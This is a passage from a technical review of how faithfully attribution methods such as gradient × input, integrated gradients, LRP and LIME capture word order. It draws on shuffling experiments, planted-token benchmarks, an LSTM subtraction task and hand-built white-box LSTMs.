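where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the accuracies on normal and altered text and $c$ is chance. If accuracy starts at 100%, $R$ equals 100 times one minus the sensitivity score, so QNLI's score of 0.21 corresponds to 79% retained. The table shows the effect of shuffling the words of both texts. ANLI poses the same kind of question as MNLI, but its annotators deliberately wrote statements that fooled strong models.

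| Model | Retained on MNLI | Retained on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 52% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32% | 18% |

The differences between tasks resemble those for BERT. Among the GLUE tasks, perturbation reduces performance most on CoLA, while the models keep most of their performance on SST-2. But the large models still make considerable use of word order. By the same measure, BERT retains 64% on MNLI in the results of Whitammer and colleagues, more than any model in the table. This comparison is rough, because their BERT was trained on MNLI while the large models answered from a prompt.

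Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the accuracy that remains on MNLI after shuffling to shortcuts in the data. Words such as "no" and "never", which shuffling leaves in the input, are common in MNLI's contradictory statements. A simple classifier given the statement without the text it refers to reaches 54.3% accuracy. Shuffling reduced the two OLMo models' accuracy by 10.2 and 6.7 points less on examples that this classifier could solve than on the rest. Examples whose source text appeared in the training data were no more robust than others, which is evidence against memorisation as the explanation.

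The models in the table answered directly, but Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, studied models that write out their reasoning first. They shuffled all the words of the written reasoning, left the question intact, and made the model answer immediately.

| Model | Mathematics: original → shuffled | Programming: original → shuffled | Science: original → shuffled |
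|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78% → 78% | 56% → 0.3% | 58% → 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% → 62% | 50% → 31% | 71% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% → 90% | 63% → 27% | 79% → 70% |

Without any reasoning text, accuracy in mathematics was at most 4%, so the shuffled words clearly helped. But this is probably weak evidence that the model understood the scrambled arguments, because the answers are whole numbers that usually appear somewhere in the reasoning, and masking all digits reduced accuracy to zero. A program can't be recovered from shuffled words this way. The same model can therefore perform almost as well without word order on one task but fail without it on another, so evidence about its attribution maps on the first task would not apply to the second.

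### Whether sentiment data are too simple

SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, may be a poor test of whether models use word order. Pham and colleagues took the SST-2 reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffles and looked up each review's highest-scoring word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The dictionary contained 300 of the 523 words. All 174 reviews with a positive top word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative. They estimate that a single word can predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 test examples they used.

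Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a model's internal state to check for the same problem. They tested whether SST-2 is too simple for a method that can credit interactions to ever beat one that can't. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It had 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. A linear classifier, or probe, predicted sentiment from the features at the last token of each text.

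On 10,103 texts that they had kept out of training, they made three checks:

- **Overlap between features.** On average, 23 of the 116 features they had selected for analysis were active in a text, and the 20 most important ones overlapped only modestly in the texts where they were active.
- **Word detection.** The activation of those 20 features had an average absolute correlation of only 0.063 with the presence of a word from a sentiment lexicon. Xie and Al-Moubayed had decided in advance that 0.25 would count as strong.
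- **Accuracy.** A bag-of-words classifier based on the lexicon reached 62.9%, against 76.1% for the probe.

They concluded that the probe does more than detect sentiment words. The results support that for this probe but don't show that SST-2 requires word order. A lexicon covers only part of the vocabulary, and the full bag-of-words model of Murdoch and colleagues reached 83.2% on the same treebank, though on different test texts. The correlations are also limited evidence, because a feature at the last token may respond to the tone of the whole text without tracking whether a word from the lexicon occurs in it. None of the three checks involved reordering the words.

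SST-2 models sometimes use word order. Lu and Datta computed position scores for four of them on short sentences with negations. In "not bad", the positions of both words mattered in all four models. In "not good", they mattered less, and hardly at all in BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, probably because these models treat "not" as a negative word by itself. Lu and Datta then added phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of positive sentences, which puts "not" directly after "good". Accuracy on these sentences fell to 85% for BERT and DistilBERT but stayed at 100% for RoBERTa and StructBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on word order. Adding a comma before the phrase raised accuracy to 99% for BERT and 96% for DistilBERT. BERT's output therefore depended on whether "not" was next to the adjective, but did not reliably depend on which side it was on.

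Pham and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by training it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then training it on the GLUE tasks. The sensitivity score rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE and from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. On SST-2 it rose from 0.31 to 0.46, but the classifier still kept 77% of its correct predictions when the researchers shuffled the words. Extra training can't make word order decisive in a task where a few strong words usually determine the answer.

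One could test attribution maps on sentences where the model certainly uses word order by selecting those for which shuffling the words changes the model's output. Pham and colleagues selected the opposite kind. It is safer to train a model on a task where order alone decides the label, because no bag-of-words model can solve it. If the model succeeds and its maps still don't respond to order, the attribution method is at fault.

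## Models trained on tasks where the order rule is known

When researchers choose the rule that decides the correct answer, they can verify that a trained network uses order before they look at its attribution maps. Arras and colleagues did this with arithmetic on short sequences of numbers, and Bastings and colleagues by planting artificial words in film reviews and online comments.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

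Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used in 1996 to test the memory of recurrent networks. The network reads a sequence of random numbers, of which only two count. Each step of the sequence has two entries. A number that counts goes in the upper entry, any other number goes in the lower entry, and the remaining entry is zero. A sequence of five steps could look like this:

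$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b \\ n_1 & 0 & n_3 & n_4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The target is $n_a + n_b$ in the addition task and $n_a - n_b$ in the subtraction task, where $n_a$ is always the earlier number. The original problem had separate markers for the two numbers. Arras and colleagues left these out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the test sequences 13 or 14. About half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs reached a good solution. They analysed 50 successful networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

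Subtraction requires order, but addition doesn't, since a bag-of-words model could add up the upper entries. For subtraction, a model given the two numbers without their order could do no better than output 0 every time, because the difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, so this model's mean squared error would be about 0.042, more than 400 times the limit, which means the 50 subtraction networks must use order.

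A network that subtracts perfectly has a derivative of +1 for the earlier number and −1 for the later one. If it reads 0.8 and then 0.6, gradient × input assigns them scores of +0.8 and −0.6. If the numbers change places, 0.6 gets +0.6 and 0.8 gets −0.8. Arras and colleagues calculated the correlation between each number and its score over 2,500 test sequences, and averaged the results over the 50 networks. On subtraction, a method that works should have a correlation of 100% for the earlier number and −100% for the later one. The last column of the table shows the share of the total absolute score that fell on the two numbers in the subtraction task.

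| Method | Addition: earlier, later | Subtraction: earlier, later | Share of score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 100.0%, 100.0% | 97.9%, −98.8% | 98% |
| LRP, no relevance to gates | 100.0%, 100.0% | 98.5%, −99.3% | 99% |
| Occlusion | 100.0%, 100.0% | 99.0%, −69.0% | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0%, 100.0% | −25.9%, −50.0% | 49% |
| LRP, half the relevance to gates | 29.0%, 51.5% | 7.7%, −28.9% | 42% |

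In subtraction, a number's gradient × input score changes sign when the two numbers swap places, which contradicts the claim that a linear approximation can't reflect order.

The test provides much less evidence about interactions. Once the positions of the two numbers are fixed, the target is linear in their values, so a linear expansion represents it exactly. The task does contain another kind of interaction, because each number's sign depends on whether the other comes before or after it. A number at step 7 counts positively if the other number follows at step 9, but negatively if the other number came at step 3. No additive model with one weight per position can do this, so the network must treat a number differently once it has read another one. A score of −0.6 on the later number doesn't show that the earlier number caused the minus sign, and the test doesn't require it to, because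 the expected scores credit each number only with its own value.

Arras and colleagues left the squared gradient norm out of their results because it performed poorly. This is unsurprising, since the derivatives, +1 and −1, both square to 1 whatever the input numbers are. They also left out integrated gradients, which had done worse than contextual decomposition and LRP in earlier comparisons.

The methods rank differently here than in the same researchers' deletion test on film reviews, where contextual decomposition did much better than gradient × input. So a method can be good at finding the words a prediction depends on but misrepresent how their order affects it, or the reverse.

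### Why some methods fail on subtraction

Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because the networks always received two relevant numbers during training, never just one. That would explain errors at the steps that contain $n_a$ and $n_b$. But only 25% of the occlusion score fell on those two steps, compared with the roughly 15% that two steps out of 13 or 14 would get by chance. Most of the score went to steps where occlusion left both relevant numbers in place.

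The problem may be that occlusion changes the input at a step to (0, 0), which never occurs in training because every step contains a number with an absolute value of at least 0.5. An addition network can ignore the lower entries, so setting one to zero does no harm, but a subtraction network may rely on them to recognise the steps to skip.

Arras and colleagues blame contextual decomposition's poor results on saturation. They think the method splits a gate's value into separate terms inaccurately when the gate is almost fully open or closed. The results also varied widely between networks. For the earlier number, the correlation had the wrong sign on average and a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

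The success of LRP depends on the rule that gives gates no relevance. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, justify this rule with a Taylor expansion. They model the relevance that arrives at a product of gate and signal as

$$R(z_g, z_s) = c \, \sigma(z_g) \tanh(z_s)$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the inputs to the gate and the signal, and $c$ is a constant. They expand this function around the nearest point where it equals zero. Since $\sigma$ is never zero, the signal must be zero at that point, and the gate can keep its current value. The gate's term in the expansion is therefore zero, and only the signal's term remains. The first-order expansion is not exact for a standard LSTM, because tanh saturates. It becomes exact if a linear function or a ReLU replaces the tanh.

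They also follow the relevance back through time, under the simplifying assumption that the new content $g_j$ depends only on the current input. For one memory cell, the relevance of step $j$ is then

$$R_j = c \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k \right) i_j \, g_j$$

Apart from the constant, this is the step's term in the weighted sum that Levy and colleagues derived for the LSTM's memory. The score depends on order through the forget gates, so if these gates are well below 1, early steps get almost no relevance.

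The arithmetic task suits this rule because none of its inputs acts mainly by changing how the network processes other inputs, as a word like "not" may do in a sentence. Arras and colleagues call the test a necessary but not sufficient requirement for trusting a method on harder problems.

### Planting a rule in real texts

Bastings and colleagues looked for a test closer to ordinary text classification. They added artificial tokens to three datasets: SST-2, with reviews of about 20 tokens; IMDB, with reviews about ten times as long; and Toxicity, a collection of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. The tokens determined the label by one of three rules:

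- Single token: "#0" gives the text the label 0, and "#1" gives it the label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label in the same way, but only if a third token also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: the label is 0 if "#0" comes before "#1" and 1 if it comes after. Neither token has any effect without the other.

Bastings and colleagues created each example by inserting the tokens at random places in a random text from the dataset and setting the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, they also inserted one token into some of the original texts and left the label unchanged. In a blog post about the study, co-authors Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has the label 0. Without "onea", it keeps its original label of 1.

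They then checked that the models had learned the rules. A bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and a BERT model both reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test sets in which every text contained a planted rule. Models trained on the original data reached 50% on the same texts, so the other words didn't predict the label. For the ordered pair, the high accuracy also shows that the models use order, because every test text contains both tokens and a bag-of-words model would do no better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the models could still do their original task.

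The ordered-pair task depends on order, as subtraction does, but it also requires an interaction between the tokens, because neither token affects the label on its own. The token-in-context task requires an interaction but does not depend on order.

The planted tokens should be the highest-scoring words in the attribution map. For rules with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues measured the share of planted tokens among the two highest-scoring words:

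$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{2\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big| \text{top}_2(x) \cap \text{planted}(x) \big|$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts. The table gives the precision for the ordered pair. LIME used 3,000 masked versions of each text.

| Method | LSTM: SST-2, IMDB, Toxicity | BERT: SST-2, IMDB, Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
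| Integrated gradients, zero vectors | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |

Random scores reached between 0.01 and 0.10 on the LSTM's texts.

### Why the results differ between models

The gradient norm was the best method on BERT, where it found both tokens almost every time, but it was among the worst on the LSTM, where it usually found only one. To find both on the LSTM, a reader would have to check, on average, the 15 highest-scoring words of an SST-2 review and the top 50 of an IMDB review. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

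Testing only the single-token rule would have missed this weakness on the film reviews, where the gradient norm reached a precision of 0.95 and 1.00 on the LSTM. Under that rule, gradient × input found every relevant token on the LSTM in all three datasets, but its precision for the token in context fell to 0.76, 0.35 and 0.68, lower than for the ordered pair in every dataset. Of these last two rules, only the ordered pair depends on order, so order was not the main obstacle for this method.

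On BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline had the same precision to two decimal places for all nine combinations of rule and dataset. BERT's design may explain both the match and the low values. The model adds each token's word and position embeddings and normalises the sum, so doubling or halving the sum has almost no effect on later layers. Gradient × input measures the effect of such rescaling, so when it is computed for the sum, it is close to zero for every token, and tiny differences decide the ranking. Integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline also rescales the input, so it has the same problem.

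Precision on BERT depended heavily on the choice of baseline. On SST-2, precision for the ordered pair was 0.31 with zero vectors, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.14 with padding tokens. On the LSTM, zero vectors did better than the unknown token on SST-2 and Toxicity, and the two were nearly equal on IMDB. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 to approximate the integral made almost no difference to these results. LIME's precision also depended on its settings. On BERT with IMDB reviews, it rose from 0.44 with 100 masked versions of each text to 0.71 with 3,000.

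*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to identifying spurious features. The planted tokens are spurious features. Most versions of integrated gradients did far better than chance on them, which is compatible with the theorem because it concerns the worst case. The precision of 0.14 with a padding-token baseline shows that an ordinary trained model can come close to that worst case if the baseline is badly chosen.

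The precision measure may also underrate methods with signed scores. Bastings and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they supported the prediction, so a token with a large negative score ranks at the bottom. A network could, for example, count "#1" as +1 towards label 1 and "#0" as −1, and double whichever comes first. When "#1" comes first, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives the correct label even though "#0" counts against it. An accurate signed attribution would give "#0" a negative score and reach a precision of only 0.5. The training texts with a single planted token make this solution less likely, since the token would shift their scores, but they don't rule it out.

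### Highlighted tokens and the rule behind them

A precision of 1.00 means that the map highlights both tokens. On BERT, the gradient norm reached 1.00 for the ordered pair in SST-2 and 0.99 for the token in context. In both cases, a reader sees two highlighted tokens but can't tell whether the label depends on their order, on both occurring, or on each of them separately. A nonlinear bag-of-words model that had learned the token-in-context rule could produce the same map.

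Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that input salience, their term for attribution scores, "does not reveal the logic of the model" or the interactions between features. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words, which is partly why they chose rules about specific tokens. For rules based on syntax, they advise repeating the whole procedure.

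Comparing the maps for the two orders would show the effect of order only with some methods. Swapping the two tokens changes the label, but the gradient norm may highlight both as strongly as before. A signed score for a fixed class could show the difference, because if both tokens support label 1 in one order, both should count against it in the other. The precision measure can't detect this change of sign because it evaluates each map separately and always relative to the predicted label. The subtraction task does test for it, so it provides better evidence that attribution scores can reflect order, even though its networks are far simpler.

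### Later tests and a control with random labels

*A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) reuses the procedure for a classifier that assigns labels to spans of text. It plants four consecutive tokens in texts from SST-2 and CoLA, "#0#1#2#3" for label 1 and "#4#5#6#7" for label 0. The model trained on these texts reached 100% accuracy on the planted examples, compared with about 50% for a model trained on the original data. This version doesn't test order, because the two sequences share no tokens and any one token identifies the label.

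Its precision fell as training continued. The paper attributes this to the model learning the planted tokens early, because they are easiest, and later learning more from the rest of the text. This weakens the procedure's assumption that only the planted tokens matter to a model with near-perfect accuracy. Such a model has learned the rule, but it may also use other words, so a map that ranks one of them above a planted token isn't necessarily wrong.

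In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran a control experiment to see what attribution maps look like when there is no rule to learn. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset, every sequence contained the same punctuation marks in a different order. A second dataset mixed full stops with commas, and a third mixed full stops with the words "the" and "table". As expected, the models performed at chance level.

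For each of 1,000 test sequences, the researchers recorded which position received the highest score. They repeated this for ten training runs and used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the combined results were from an even spread over the positions. The distance is 0 for an even spread and grows towards 1 as the results become less even. On BERT, the distances across the three datasets were 0.39 to 0.53 for plain gradients and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. On ModernBERT, the distances for plain gradients ranged from 0.05 to 0.66. With full stops and commas, ModernBERT's plain gradients were strongly biased towards the start of the sequence.

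A preference for certain positions is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a rule about order. Kamp and colleagues say the preferences come from the attribution methods rather than the models. This is partly supported by the differences between methods on the same network, but a network trained on random labels still computes some function, which may be more sensitive to its first tokens. Kamp and colleagues also measured how the probability of the correct label changed when they removed the top-scoring token or everything around it, and the average changes were close to zero. These averages don't show whether the preferences come from the methods or the models, because with random labels the increases and decreases cancel out even if each one is large.

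This objection applies much less to the subtraction results. A general preference for early or late positions would not make the scores follow the values of the two numbers, with opposite signs, in networks that have been shown to subtract. The planted tokens were placed at random, so such a preference is unlikely to produce high precision.

Tests on newer language models often lack a known rule of this kind. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a test for models that generate text one token at a time. The test removes or adds 5% of the tokens at each step, following the attribution scores, and measures how often the prediction changes. This can show whether the highlighted tokens matter, but not whether their order does, because the remaining tokens stay in their original order. *The Attribution Contract for Generative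 Language Models* argues that a faithfulness test must alter the features that the attribution covers and then measure the same output again. For order, such a test would swap the two planted tokens, remeasure the same output, and check whether the scores had predicted the change.

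## Networks whose weights were set by hand

A network that has learned to subtract must use the order of the numbers, but its accuracy doesn't show how it keeps track of which came first. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. The networks solve their tasks perfectly, and readers can follow the computation step by step, so any error in an attribution map comes from the attribution method.

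### Tasks and designs

The inputs are strings of symbols, and there are three tasks:

- **Counting.** Does the string contain more a's than b's? The answer is yes for "aaab" and no for "bbbba". Order is irrelevant, so a linear bag-of-words model could solve this task.
- **Subsequences.** Does the string contain ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other symbols in between? "Ab" counts and "ba" doesn't, so no bag-of-words model could solve it.
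- **Brackets.** Which closing bracket must come next? After "[([]" it is ")", because "(" is the last bracket still open. This requires keeping track of nesting.

Each symbol enters the network as a vector with a 1 in the entry for that symbol and 0 everywhere else.

For the counting task, Hao used an LSTM with a single memory cell. A large constant holds all the gates almost fully open, so the memory loses nothing, and the new content at each step is

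$$g_t = \tanh\big(u\,(x_{t,a} - x_{t,b})\big)$$

With Hao's value of $u = 0.5$, each "a" raises the memory by 0.46 and each "b" lowers it by 0.46. The score for "yes" is the tanh of the final memory, and the score for "no" is a constant, 0.22. In "aaab", the gradient × input score is +0.18 for each "a" and −0.18 for the "b". Hao expected a good method to give "a" and "b" scores of about the same size with opposite signs, as gradient × input does here.

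Hao also tested a signed counterpart of the gradient norm, called "saliency" in the paper, which adds up the plain derivatives at each position, including those for symbols that don't occur there. In the counting network, the derivatives for a and b are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the map is zero at every position.

Hao built two networks for the subsequence task. The first has seven counters. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the listed subsequences. After "aaabbc" the counts are 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The answer is yes if any of the last three is above zero.

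The second network imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol. The network has one hidden unit for every combination of state and symbol, and only the unit for the current state and the latest symbol is active. The forget gate clears the memory at every step, so the network retains nothing about the earlier symbols except the current state.

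The bracket network stores the open brackets in a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to be removed. A stack with room for $k$ brackets uses $2k + 1$ memory cells. One cell contains the top bracket, $k - 1$ cells contain the brackets below it, and the rest record the height of the stack and whether it is empty. The network stores "(" as 1 and "[" as −1. After "([(()", the open brackets are "([(", so the top cell contains 1 and the cells below it contain 1 and −1.

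### The string "acb" on two networks

The answer for "acb" is yes because the a comes before the b. The c doesn't affect the answer, since neither ac nor cb is on the list. In the counter network, a b that follows an a raises the fifth counter, which gives "yes" a score of 0.54 against a constant 0.27 for "no". The automaton moves to a state for strings that contain an a, then to one for strings that contain an a and a c, and finally, on reading the b, to a state that means "yes". Both networks answer no to the reversed string, "bca".

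The two networks give the same answer to every string, but their attribution maps differ. Gradient × input correctly marks the a and the b on the counter network, but marks only the last symbol on the automaton network. The second map is wrong to leave out the a, because removing the a leaves "cb", for which the answer is no. The a is probably missing because it can influence the automaton's output only through the state at each later step. The units that update the state behave almost like switches, so their derivatives are near zero, and multiplying these derivatives across steps makes the gradient for the a very small.

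Gradients and integrated gradients are meant to satisfy an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, which says that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, however they are built. Hao's two networks give the same answers but different scores, so the axiom doesn't require their attributions to match. They may also respond differently to inputs that are not symbols, such as half an "a", and a derivative measures the response to such inputs. Two networks can therefore appear to use word order in the same way on every real string and still have different attribution maps.

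In the string "aacb", both a's precede the b, and Hao counts both as relevant, but some attribution maps leave out at least one a and others mark the c. Occlusion can miss both a's because it removes one symbol at a time, and the remaining a is enough for a "yes" answer.

### Zero gradients in the bracket network

On the bracket network, every gradient method gives every symbol a score of zero. The cause is saturation in the cell for the top bracket, whose new content is

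$$g_{t,k} = \tanh(m\,s_t), \qquad s_t = 2^k \alpha_t + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} 2^{j-1} h_{t-1,j}$$

Here $m$ is a large constant, $h_{t-1,j}$ is the stored value of the bracket at height $j$, and $\alpha_t$ is 1 for "(", −1 for "[" and 0 for a closing bracket. If the network reads an opening bracket, the first term outweighs all the others and the new bracket goes on top. If it reads a closing bracket, the first term is zero, and the highest bracket below the top determines the sign.

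The derivative of $\tanh(z)$ is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$. It is 1 at $z = 0$, 0.07 at $z = 2$ and about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ at $z = 16$. With $k = 4$, reading "(" with an empty stack gives $s_t = 16$, and $m$ makes the argument much larger. The computer then rounds the tanh to exactly 1 and its derivative to exactly 0. Each route from the output to the input contributes the product of its derivatives to the gradient, so one zero removes the contribution of every route through that unit.

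The zero gradient is correct because making "(" slightly weaker would not change the output. But replacing "(" with "[" would change the predicted bracket.

Integrated gradients should handle saturation better. By completeness, the attributions cannot all be zero when the input has an open bracket and the baseline has none, because the output differs between the two. The all-zero map must therefore be a numerical error. On the path from baseline to input, the tanh rises from 0 to 1 within a tiny stretch near the start, and a sum over evenly spaced steps can miss that rise.

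LRP does find the matching bracket, because it doesn't use the derivative of the tanh. Suppose the network has read "([((" and now reads ")". The third bracket has to return to the top of the stack. The three brackets below the top contribute to $s_t$ in the ratio 1 : −2 : 4, which sums to 3, so this step gives the third bracket 4/3 of the relevance, the "[" −2/3 and the first bracket 1/3. The correct bracket gets the highest score, though the others get some relevance too. However, Hao found that when the computer rounds a small value to zero, LRP passes no relevance through it, which can leave an attribution map blank.

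### Nearly identical networks with different maps

Hao also varied saturation directly by setting the constant $u$ in the counter design to 8, 16 and 64. The three versions are almost the same network, because $\tanh(u)$ is within one part in a million of 1 for all three values, but the gradient methods produced different maps for each.

A calculation for the new content from a single a, $g = \tanh(u)$, shows how this can happen. The last column approximates integrated gradients with 50 evenly spaced steps, ending at the full input.

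| $u$ | Counter step | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, exact | Integrated gradients, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.0000036 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.00 | $8 \times 10^{-13}$ | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 1.00 | $7 \times 10^{-54}$ | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Gradient × input depends on how flat the tanh is at the input, which has almost no effect on what the network computes. The exact integrated gradients are the same for the last three networks, as the axiom requires, but the approximation people use in practice differs between them. More steps would reduce the error. The map alone doesn't directly show that more steps are needed, but a user can check whether the scores add up to the change in output.

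### Removing symbols until the answer changes

To compare the methods quantitatively, Hao removed symbols in order of their scores and recorded how much of the string had to be removed before the network changed its answer. Lower figures are better. The table shows the results for the counter network on the subsequence task.

| Order of removal | Share removed before the answer changed |
|---|---|
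| Best possible order | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% |
| Random | 96.1% |
| Sum of derivatives ("saliency") | 97.8% |

Even the best possible removal order has to delete a large part of the string before the answer changes, because the answer stays yes as long as one listed subsequence survives. On a scale where random removal scores 0% and the best possible order scores 100%, integrated gradients scored 91% and gradient × input scored 57%. The sum of derivatives did no better than random removal.

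On the automaton network, all the gradient methods were close to random, while occlusion needed to remove 52.6%. The gradient methods' success on the counter network was therefore due as much to that network's design as to the methods. An evaluation on either network alone would have reached the wrong conclusion about gradients.

Removal tests are more trustworthy here than on trained networks, because a hand-set network responds correctly to strings with missing symbols. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the difference using image networks whose weights they also set by hand. Their ranking of attribution methods by a deletion test had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a ranking based on the pixels the network was known to use. When they altered the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.47. For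 a test that inserts pixels, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

### Whether trained networks behave like this

One objection is that training would never produce such networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) give this objection some support in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM by hand that recognises any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It was correct on every test string, up to 1,500 of each letter, while their best trained network first failed at 73 of each. The hand-set weights were not an optimum of the usual training objectives, so training would move away from them even if it started there.

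The bracket network is probably the least realistic of Hao's designs. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) notes that saturated LSTMs can count but don't have enough memory for a stack, and that trained LSTMs tend to fail on tasks that need one. Hao's network avoids this limit by fixing the size of the stack in advance.

Evidence on saturation in trained LSTMs is mixed:

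- *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) counts a gate as saturated if its value is below 0.1 or above 0.9. By this standard, the gates in the upper layers of a trained LSTM were nearly binary, but those in the first layer were not.
- *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) found that the gate values of an ordinary LSTM trained to translate German into English were spread fairly evenly.
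- Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, found forget gates close to 0 or 1 in an LSTM trained on newspaper text, and memory values that clustered around whole numbers, as in a counter. When they marked the phrases in the text with brackets, one memory cell had a correlation of 0.998 with the depth of nesting.

The gradient also depends on how saturated the gates are. A gate with a value of 0.9 has a derivative of 0.09, about a third of the maximum of 0.25. Hao's counter networks use a constant of 50 to hold their gates open, which gives a derivative of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Trained LSTMs that resemble Hao's counters can therefore still have usable gradients, and they are much less likely to produce a map of exact zeros.

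Milder versions of these failures also occur in trained networks. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs on sequences of 100 steps that were random noise except for one informative stretch. When that stretch ran from step 30 to step 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used those steps. Its gradient map highlighted only the last few steps, and the overlap with the informative stretch was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. This resembles the automaton network's map of "acb", although Ismail and colleagues attribute their result to gradients that shrink as they pass back through the forget gates.

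In trained Transformers, *AtP* (2024) found that saturated attention causes gradient estimates to miss important internal components. In language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang (2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*) traced most of the error in such estimates to nonlinear parts later in the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Checking whether one unit is saturated is therefore a poor test of whether its gradient can be trusted. Both studies concern internal components rather than words, but the linear approximation is the same.

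Hao replies to the objection by arguing that nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network uses. If a method works on counters but fails on automata, its map of a trained network is hard to interpret until someone finds out which of the two the network resembles. Later work supports this reply. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Transformers to work out the final order of some objects after a series of rearrangements, a task in which the order of the steps matters. Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and in some cases models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different ones. A network can also perform well on a task with a known rule without using all the intended features. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier that reached 100% accuracy even though it ignored the objects in the centre that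 they had meant it to use.

*Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler that turns short programs into Transformer weights, acknowledges that results on such models "do not necessarily generalise to real models". Hao's error rates likewise don't indicate how often a method fails on trained networks. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method works on any LSTM, and Hao's networks provide several.

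An attribution map's dependence on the network's design can be useful. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two types of small network to add numbers modulo 59, and used input gradients to help tell their algorithms apart. For each pair of numbers, they compared the gradients for the two numbers. The average similarity was 99% in one network and 33% in the other, which showed that the first was not using an algorithm that multiplies its inputs. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level details. Gradients can therefore distinguish two networks that are equivalent at the level a reader cares about.

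## Subject-verb agreement and other grammatical tests

In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with its subject, "keys", and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg turned such agreement into a test for neural networks in 2016. The network reads the words before the verb and must choose between the singular and plural forms. Researchers use the term "attractor" for a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does here.

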